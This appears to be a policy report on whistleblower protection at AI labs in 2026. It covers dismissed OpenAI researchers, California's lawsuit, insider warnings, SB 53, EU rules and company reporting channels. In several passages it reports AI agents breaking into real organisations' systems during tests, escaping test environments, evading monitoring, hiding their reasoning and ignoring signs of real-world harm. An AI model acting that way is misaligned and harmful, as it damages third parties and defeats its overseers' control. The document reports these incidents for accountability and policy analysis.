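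The rules on talking to staff matter most for whistleblowing. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management therefore can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

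These rules protect OpenAI from rumours and the loss of trade secrets, and they include some safeguards. Apollo can ask to speak to more people. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This tells readers more than saying nothing would, but they may never learn what the employee said.

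### Lawsuits and inquiries

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced the assessors. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the return of any improper profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

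OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem. No court has ruled on the claims. According to press reports, the suit is about testing rather than the three dismissals, but it could help later whistleblowers. An employee who tells a manager that a test is dangerously insecure can now cite the state attorney general's view that such testing is illegal. That would make it easier to show reasonable cause under section 1102.5, at least until a court decides otherwise.

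The three researchers do not appear to have sued OpenAI by December 2026. Californian law generally allows years for such claims, so the lack of a suit is little evidence of how strong their case is. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued that company in a California court in June 2026, about nine months after it fired him. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he says he had repeatedly complained to supervisors about the safety of xAI's Grok chatbot and lost his job shortly before he was due to present the issues to company leaders. Kim's complaints at least went to people whom section 1102.5 covers. If the OpenAI researchers did sue, they could ask for the investigation file, which would probably resolve more of the open questions than any further public statement. Their contracts might instead require private arbitration,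 as Sarah Wynn-Williams's did, and the file could then remain secret.

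## Insider warnings about unreleased models, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned about the companies' unreleased models. Some spoke under their own names, and others talked to reporters anonymously. They said the technology was becoming more powerful than anyone knew how to control. Their published warnings did not accuse either company of breaking a law, and general whistleblower laws rarely protect warnings of that kind.

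### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first phase of training, which gives a model its general knowledge. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said both were racing towards AI that could improve itself, and that the people building it earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives spoke more calmly to the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

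Coxon's interviews were more measured. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*), and he did not think that existing models threatened civilisation. He worried about what came next, because he thought a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it but never called it fake.

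Coxon had first-hand knowledge of what his colleagues said and how the models behaved. He reported that staff talked of "crunch time" and the "endgame", and that models recognising when they were being tested had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Other employees could confirm or deny both claims. He also told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. A pretraining researcher has only a modest advantage over outsiders in making such a forecast. Coxon had also worked at Anthropic for just four months, which gave him little time to learn how its managers behave under pressure.

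He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he could fairly say he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but this seems unlikely to have biased him, since he criticized OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic. Unlike Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024, he gave up equity that had not yet vested, though it might have been worth a great deal because Anthropic was about to list its shares.

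### How colleagues and critics replied

Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation but later told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI. Two of its senior safety researchers expressed much stronger concern. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

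These replies are good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately, but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true, because Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check against past cases. Such estimates aren't new. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when people more senior than Coxon said much the same.

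Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon did not tell people what to do. This is a little unfair, since Coxon suggested agreements between rival companies to slow down, or a temporary industry-wide ban on some advances in capability, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic could begin with limits on AI that improves itself.

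Other critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction as a form of marketing, to make their products sound powerful, raise their valuations and invite regulation that only large incumbents can afford. This suspicion fits a chief executive before a stock-market listing better than it fits Coxon, who gave up his stake in Anthropic. It could apply to employees who still hold shares, although telling investors that their employer has no plan is unlikely to raise the share price.

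### The New York City Council hearing

KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that people from the AI companies, some of whom had recently left, testified on 5 October at a New York City Council hearing on the risks of AI. A city council has little power over a training run in another state, but testifying to one could give the witnesses legal protection. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects workers who tell a public body about what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if their employer has broken no law. Elected local bodies count as public bodies, and the section also covers former employees.

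A researcher employed in New York who told the council about one dangerous model might therefore have had protection that a newspaper's source lacks. A general warning about extinction would probably not be specific enough. Staff at the companies' California offices would also find it hard to rely on a New York statute.

### What Anthropic told Congress

The companies had already disclosed some failures themselves. On 30 July Anthropic revealed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. An outside evaluator, Irregular, ran the test environment. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected. The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public products. The earliest of the three incidents was in April. Anthropic began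 looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face.

On 10 August Representative Greg Casar and 21 other House Democrats sent Anthropic 17 questions and asked it to publish the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). One question was whether anyone inside or outside Anthropic had warned it of such an incident. Another was how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside the environment it was supposed to stay in, and how many of those events the company had disclosed.

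According to a second letter from Casar (2026), Anthropic replied on 24 August but answered neither question. By his account, the company had also withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the other questions. It said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs but did not say which models and dates they covered or whether the three incidents were the only ones. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September.

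Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep the logs private, since publishing them could expose the victims or show attackers what had worked. But Casar pointed out that without the logs, nobody outside the company could test its assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. His question about earlier warnings was also sensible, because OpenAI had acknowledged in its report that an internal team noticed its agents' unauthorised messages in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and that nobody escalated them.

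On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published a fuller assessment. Gonzales reports that the company had found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering material for an independent review by METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which said that the models appeared to believe the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims", because there was evidence that the models had discounted signs that they were on the real internet and carried on despite the possible harm.

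Some of the new findings were reassuring. When Anthropic reran one case and told Claude Mythos 5 plainly that its actions were affecting the real internet, the model mostly stopped. Still, Casar had been right to ask whether there were more incidents and to doubt the explanation. He could not force Anthropic to answer his remaining questions, because only a committee can issue a subpoena and all 22 signatories belonged to the minority party.

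### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, gave a rough figure for the number of incidents, which Anthropic had left open. The article reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including escaping test environments, hijacking websites and trying to get around monitoring. Mills attributes the figure only to "sources". Some of the cases happened in the real world, and many were not yet public.

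The number is less alarming than it sounds. It includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most of the cases had caused no known harm. The companies also conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and a problem in 4% of 500,000 runs would produce 20,000 incidents. In one published example, Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of runs, but the company had designed the task to be impossible without escaping.

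Anthropic reported four incidents while sources spoke of tens of thousands because Anthropic was counting break-ins at other organisations and the sources were counting almost any troubling behaviour at two companies. OpenAI's disclosures used another standard. According to Mother Jones, it described six instances of concerning behaviour on 16 September, and nine days later it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI did not consider any of those interactions a breach.

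OpenAI told Axios that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Altman admitted that its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". The company does not seem to have disputed the figure.

The sources also revealed a disagreement that the official statements had not mentioned. Some people at OpenAI regarded the Hugging Face attack as a one-off and expected later incidents to be milder. Other executives and safety researchers in the industry doubted that companies could prevent all such behaviour, because models find routes that no one had thought to block.

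### The report of 24 November

Two months later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources for the view that AI's power was outgrowing human control dangerously fast. Some of them said that internal models had hidden or misrepresented their reasoning. The source count covers the whole report, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* and Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* show that support for particular claims varies. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that some employees thought the problems could still be fixed.

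| Claim | Who supports it | What the companies answered |
|---|---|---|
| The companies are struggling to control their unreleased models | More than two dozen sources, taken together | OpenAI has new safety requirements that could slow releases |
| Models much smarter than people will be able to trick them | One researcher | No specific answer reported |
| Executives may put profit before safety | "Multiple" employees | Anthropic might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" |
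| Companies should stop training new models | Some insiders, though others disagree | Anthropic delayed pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security |

The first claim has the most support, but "struggling" could mean anything from an occasional failed test to a model that nobody can safely run. The second claim, which is the most quotable, is one person's prediction.

Anthropic also told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", conceding an important point to the critics. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so not selling a model would not have stopped them. Business Today reports that the companies were considering limiting advanced models to business, scientific and mathematical uses. Researchers warned that even internal testing carried risks.

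Anthropic had already listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its share prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware. An employee who complained to the SEC that the company was hiding this danger from investors would therefore have a weak case. A complaint about a specific incident could be stronger, because a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened.

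### How much weight to give anonymous accounts

The insiders have seen models that nobody outside has used, and some had reason to fear for their jobs because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers weeks before the November report. Hubinger and Marks could use their names because they were giving opinions. Someone who described how an unreleased model behaved in a particular test would probably breach a confidentiality agreement. Anonymous insiders can therefore disclose facts that people signing an open letter cannot, but few of the November claims that other outlets repeated included a test, a date or a result.

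Readers can't check the accounts. In a note in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), the editors conceded that the September warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". But they thought ignoring the warnings would be reckless, because they had spoken to dozens of people at the companies over several months and found them increasingly worried. An editor who knows the sources' names and jobs can judge the sources better than a reader can, but would still have trouble judging whether a model is out of control.

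The sources may also be unrepresentative. OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands of people, and those content with their employer have little reason to call a reporter. Two dozen worried colleagues may have formed their opinion together, as the OpenAI researchers who criticised its security in 2024 may have done. Some evidence suggests that the concern is wider. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) puts the number at more than 1,100. But people can support such tools without thinking that any current model is out of control.

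California's lawsuit cites more than 80 losses of control, which partly supports the September report. That is far more than the public knew about in the summer but far fewer than the report's tens of thousands, and the two counts almost certainly use different definitions.

The best argument for acting on these accounts is that the companies hold nearly all the evidence. If Congress waits for proof, a company can delay regulation by not answering letters, as Casar's experience suggests. But a law based on unnamed sources could reflect the views of one faction inside a company, or favor large developers over smaller rivals. Measures that place a greater burden on companies should require more proof. The accounts seem a good enough reason to demand logs and a count of incidents under a common definition, which would be a small burden if the sources are wrong. A ban on training would be a much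 larger one, and would require evidence about particular models that the accounts do not contain.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the fears as a distraction. He said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, but thought that civil and criminal liability already gave developers a strong reason to be careful. Nvidia sells chips to the labs, so he has an interest in the outcome. Liability also works poorly against the disasters the insiders fear, because no company could pay for the damage.

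### What lawmakers did next

After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Tom's Hardware reports that his proposal would put people who develop the technology in prison for 20 years, and that a Democratic congresswoman has also called for a ban. The Trump administration, by contrast, won unanimous G20 support in early September for guidelines that favour lighter regulation of AI, and the White House accord later that month was voluntary.

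Democrats reacted quickly to the November report. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. Casar urged his party to make oversight of the AI companies a priority and said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Many of them would probably refuse to testify in public, for the same reasons they spoke to Axios anonymously. Committee staff could instead interview them in private, check who they were and what they had seen, and then ask the companies for the matching records, by subpoena if necessary.

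## California's SB 53, the EU's rules and the companies' own reporting channels

Two new sets of rules protect some of the people who warn about dangerous AI. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers certain reports of catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, its main law on AI, from retaliation. The Californian law covers only some of a developer's own employees, while the EU rules also cover contractors and suppliers. AI companies also have their own reporting policies, but in July 2025 OpenAI was the only leading developer that had published one.

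### Whom SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added whistleblower rules to the Labor Code as sections 1107 to 1107.2. They apply to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

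Few of a developer's staff qualify for the new protection. A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or damage to property.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and does harm.
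- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities fits this definition, and a security engineer who guards the weights probably does. A pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon probably does not, nor does an engineer who maintains data centres or billing software. Yet any of them might notice a strange entry in an access log or hear that a colleague had skipped a test. The law doesn't list job titles, so some employees would learn whether it covered them only after reporting something and going to court.

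SB 53 does not cover freelancers or suppliers' staff. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, and contractors often outnumber employees in the industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The governor's expert panel had also recommended protecting contractors. The California Legislature's analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the late amendments. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details of those changes.

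Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies were worried about their trade secrets, and that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. These concerns are a better argument against protecting leaks to the press than against protecting contractors, because SB 53 covers only reports to government and within the company. Contractors may also be the first to notice a problem. The people who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 got in through a contractor's environment.

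Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed special whistleblower rules for one industry. They argued that researchers often disagree about what is risky and that employers need a clear line between protected reports and ordinary disagreements. They also claimed that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects people who report dangers to public health, but its whistleblower section covers fraud and securities violations.

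### What a covered employee may report

A covered employee may report activities that pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also do one of three things in the incident:

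1. Give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

Risks from the federal government's lawful activities are excluded, which could matter to staff who work on military contracts.

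Under SB 53, an employee who reports a danger needs only reasonable cause to believe that it exists. The San Francisco Public Press seems to misread the law when it claims that it mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. Several of the critical safety incidents do require actual harm, but those definitions determine which employees the law covers and what the company must report to the state. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy makes a better objection when she says that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to predict the damage. An engineer doesn't need proof but may have no idea whether a fault could kill five people or 500.

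The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could have a stronger case under SB 53 than under the general laws. They worked on safety, so they may well have been covered employees. Tomek Korbak says he warned for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think, which is close to the risk of a model evading its developer's control. He would still need to identify a specific danger on the scale the law requires and show that he told someone on the law's list of recipients, and conversations with METR would not count.

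That list consists of the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and other covered employees who can investigate or correct the problem. It omits California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives incident reports from developers and the public under SB 53. An employee who warned that office about a lawful but dangerous activity might therefore have no protection, even though the same warning to the attorney general's hotline would be protected.

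### What SB 53 does for other employees

Covered employees may also report violations of SB 53 itself. Other employees can do so under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves for them. For these employees, the most useful part of SB 53 may be the new duties it places on companies, because they can report any breach as a violation of law.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by outsiders or insiders. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

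Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about OpenAI's weak security probably described nothing illegal. Under SB 53, a similar memo today could qualify for protection if it showed that the company was breaking its own published security commitments. This is an improvement, but its value depends on how precisely the company words those commitments, because the law sets no minimum standard of security. A promise to use "appropriate" controls is much harder to break than a promise that two people must approve every transfer of model weights.

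### The internal channel and the remedies

Under SB 53, a large developer must let covered employees report anonymously within the company, and must update them monthly on its investigation and the action it has taken. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing, so the board can no longer rely entirely on managers to pass on warnings.

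Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights and may not use contracts to stop them from making protected reports. If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to their dismissal or other punishment, the burden of proof shifts to the company, as it does under section 1102.5.

An employee who wins can recover legal fees. While the case continues, a court can order a temporary remedy if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. But the section does not mention back pay, damages or a deadline for suing, and *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the unclear remedies. Remedies in other state laws are also available to employees and may fill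 some of these gaps. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million, which apply to offences such as failing to follow the framework, not to retaliation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves employee protection to existing state law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law provides that protection, and it might have covered witnesses at the New York City Council hearing. It has no threshold of 50 victims and protects individual independent contractors, so a freelance engineer may be safer reporting a problem in New York than in California. But the worker must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body.

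Illinois employees can rely on their state's general Whistleblower Act, regardless of what the state's frontier AI law adds. Since January 2025, the act has covered good-faith reports to a government agency or a supervisor about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

### How protection works in the EU

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 required member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Koivula and Koch's guide to the rules for people in AI lists employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers among those the directive covers. To be protected, a person must have learned of the breach through work and have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

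Whistleblowers covered by the EU Whistleblower Directive can report to their employer or go directly to a public authority. The Directive also protects going public, including to the press, if the authorities did not act in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A source who talks to a newspaper usually has no protection under US law.

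Workers also face a lighter burden of proof than in California. Under Article 21, they only have to show that they made a report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal. The court presumes that the report was the reason, and the employer has to prove otherwise. Workers cannot waive these rights by contract, and a confidentiality clause does not make them liable for a disclosure if they reasonably thought it was necessary to reveal the breach they were reporting. Each member state has written the rules into its own law, so remedies vary.

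Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), argued in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* that existing rules on product safety may have protected some earlier reports about AI. The Directive also covers the security of network and information systems, which might help someone who reports weak security.

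The Directive protects reports of breaches, so it doesn't cover every danger. But the AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents. A danger that would be lawful under US federal law may therefore be a breach in the EU. The act applies to these companies wherever they are based, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

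### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, launched a reporting tool in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a model's provider can use it to send reports and documents in any EU language. They can stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Members of the public can use a separate complaints tool, but they must identify themselves.

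The AI Office confirms receipt of a disclosure within seven working days and says within fourteen whether the case is within its powers, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It aims to report back on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

An engineer in San Francisco could also use the tool, but that would not stop her employer from firing her. AIWI says the Directive protects people whose contracts are under EU law, so most American staff would be relying on the AI Office to keep their names secret.

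### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, mainly to simplify it and postpone some duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change Article 87 or the date on which whistleblower protection began.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, will now apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, an employee who warns that such a system falls short of those rules may not be reporting a breach. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to staff at the frontier developers, are already in force.

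The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises, demand documents and fine companies over these systems. The reporting tool covers whatever the Office supervises, so more people can now use it.

### The companies' own policies

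OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published theirs. It began a campaign to persuade them to publish their policies. According to The Information, one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

OpenAI (2026) issued a longer version of its policy on 12 January. It covers employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, a much wider group than SB 53 protects. They may report concerns to any government authority, including Congress and California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. In 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that staff needed the company's permission to do this. The policy does not allow disclosures to the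 press, except those that EU law protects.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. It investigates reports of misconduct and aims to give an update within 30 days. Its Compliance team reviews safety concerns with technical experts, but the company says this is not a formal investigation. The team may refer a concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the right people have already considered it. This process is sensible for honest disagreements about risk, but it gives less help to someone who thinks those people made a reckless decision.

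In its policy, OpenAI promises to tell anyone who raises a safety concern when the review has finished, but it does not mention the monthly updates that SB 53 requires for covered employees. It may well provide them in practice. The policy also lists "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct, under the heading of business records. This gives some support to OpenAI's complaint that the researchers it dismissed in October had used Signal, although the policy does not name any approved or forbidden apps.

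AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's expanded policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had given OpenAI detailed advice on the previous version, so it was partly judging changes it had asked for.

Anthropic has since published a policy, which covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments. Under the October 2024 version of those commitments, staff could report breaches anonymously to a designated officer, and reports about that officer would go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns in public. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's plan to check whether it was following the new policy, but wanted to know how the policy related to the company's other rules. AIWI was also unsure of the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that the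 law protects staff who report these breaches internally. SB 53 could provide that basis if the breached commitment also appears in the framework Anthropic must publish.

xAI told a survey that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI's employees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). That is a weak reason, because job applicants and regulators could also learn from the policy. Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation. As listed companies, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, must also let employees report accounting problems anonymously to the board's audit committee. Neither measure tells a researcher who would investigate a warning about a dangerous model.

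The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also asked the companies how independent their investigators were. The answers in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) include a claim that a company's whistleblowing team can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. This would be a valuable safeguard, but the answers are self-reported.

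A written policy also helps only if staff know about it and trust it. *Call on AI Companies*, a post supporting AIWI's campaign, reports that many of the current and former insiders interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. It gives no percentage, and people willing to talk to a whistleblower group may be more distrustful than their colleagues, so the interviews are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. The post adds that none of the major AI companies publishes figures on how well its system works. Outsiders would learn more from counts of reports, investigations and retaliation complaints than from the policy itself.

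### An engineer and a contractor

Suppose a developer shares a restricted model with a few customers, and two people discover that outsiders can also use it through a supplier's system. One is an engineer who works on the developer's billing software, and the other works for the supplier. Nobody has copied the weights.

| Person | Whom they may tell | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer in California | Her manager, a colleague who can investigate, the police or another government agency | Section 1102.5, if she reasonably suspects a violation of law |
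| Supplier's employee in California | The supplier's managers, the police or another government agency | Section 1102.5 against the supplier, but doubtful against the developer |
| Freelancer in California | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence | Federal immunity from trade-secret claims, but usually nothing against losing the contract |
| Engineer or contractor in the EU | Their employer, a national authority or the AI Office; the press in limited cases | The Whistleblower Directive, if the problem is a breach of EU law |

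The engineer in California has a fairly good case, because using a computer system without permission is often a crime. She may also be able to cite a breach of the developer's published framework, if the framework promised the controls that failed. But she is probably not a covered employee, so SB 53 gives her no right to use the anonymous channel or receive monthly updates.

If she worked on security incidents instead, she could use the channel and also report a catastrophic danger. But a claim of catastrophic danger might not fit this case well, because SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and outsiders who direct the model step by step would arguably be providing it. She would do better to report the unauthorised access itself.

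The supplier's employee is less protected. If the developer asked the supplier to remove her from the project, she might have to persuade a court that the developer was also her employer. OpenAI's policy would cover her if OpenAI were the developer, but it tells contractors to go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. Her employer may be responsible for the weakness she wants to report.

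In the EU, both people could report directly to the AI Office, and the contractor's protection would also cover early termination of a contract. The main uncertainty is whether the model is on the EU market. If the developer shared it only with American customers, the AI Act's security duties might not apply, and the two would have to rely on another EU law, such as the rules on network security.

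### Enforcement so far

Outsiders can see little of how these laws are working. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public-records law, though the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor or federal agencies. From 1 January 2027, he must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about the reports he has reviewed, which should give the first official indication of whether staff are using SB 53.

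The AI Office gained its formal enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" with the company. A whistleblower's report could therefore lead to a private discussion that may fix the problem quickly but would leave the public unaware of the report.

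## The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No federal law clearly stops an AI company from firing an engineer who warns the government about a dangerous but lawful project. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would prohibit such firings. It would also protect people who report that a company secures its models poorly. Two other Republicans and three Democrats co-sponsored the bill, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

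### Who could report, and what

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, with no minimum for revenue or computing power. Unlike California's SB 53, it does not require the whistleblower to work on safety, so a pretraining researcher or a freelance tester could use it. A supplier's employee could use it against the supplier, but might struggle to sue the developer for having her removed from a project.

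The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is any security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI by theft or other means. A violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The danger provision is the main change because it does not require a breach of any law. A breach of a state law such as SB 53 would not by itself count as a violation.

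The Act would protect whistleblowers who turn out to be wrong, provided they reasonably believed that what they reported fit one of these definitions. A sincere belief that no reasonable colleague would share would not qualify, so the test is stricter than the good faith test Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

The act would protect whistleblowers who report to the attorney general, a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect those who report to a supervisor, or to someone else working for the employer who they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. Dodd-Frank does not protect someone who has told only their manager, but this act would. It would not protect someone for telling a journalist.

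The bill does not require any agency to investigate a report or to keep the whistleblower's name secret. It also would not create the expert contact point in government that William Saunders requested.

### From a complaint to a court

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, which would apply the rules it uses for airline whistleblowers. Those rules shift the burden of proof to the employer in the same way as California's section 1102.5. After 180 days without a final decision, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury, unless the worker had delayed the case in bad faith.

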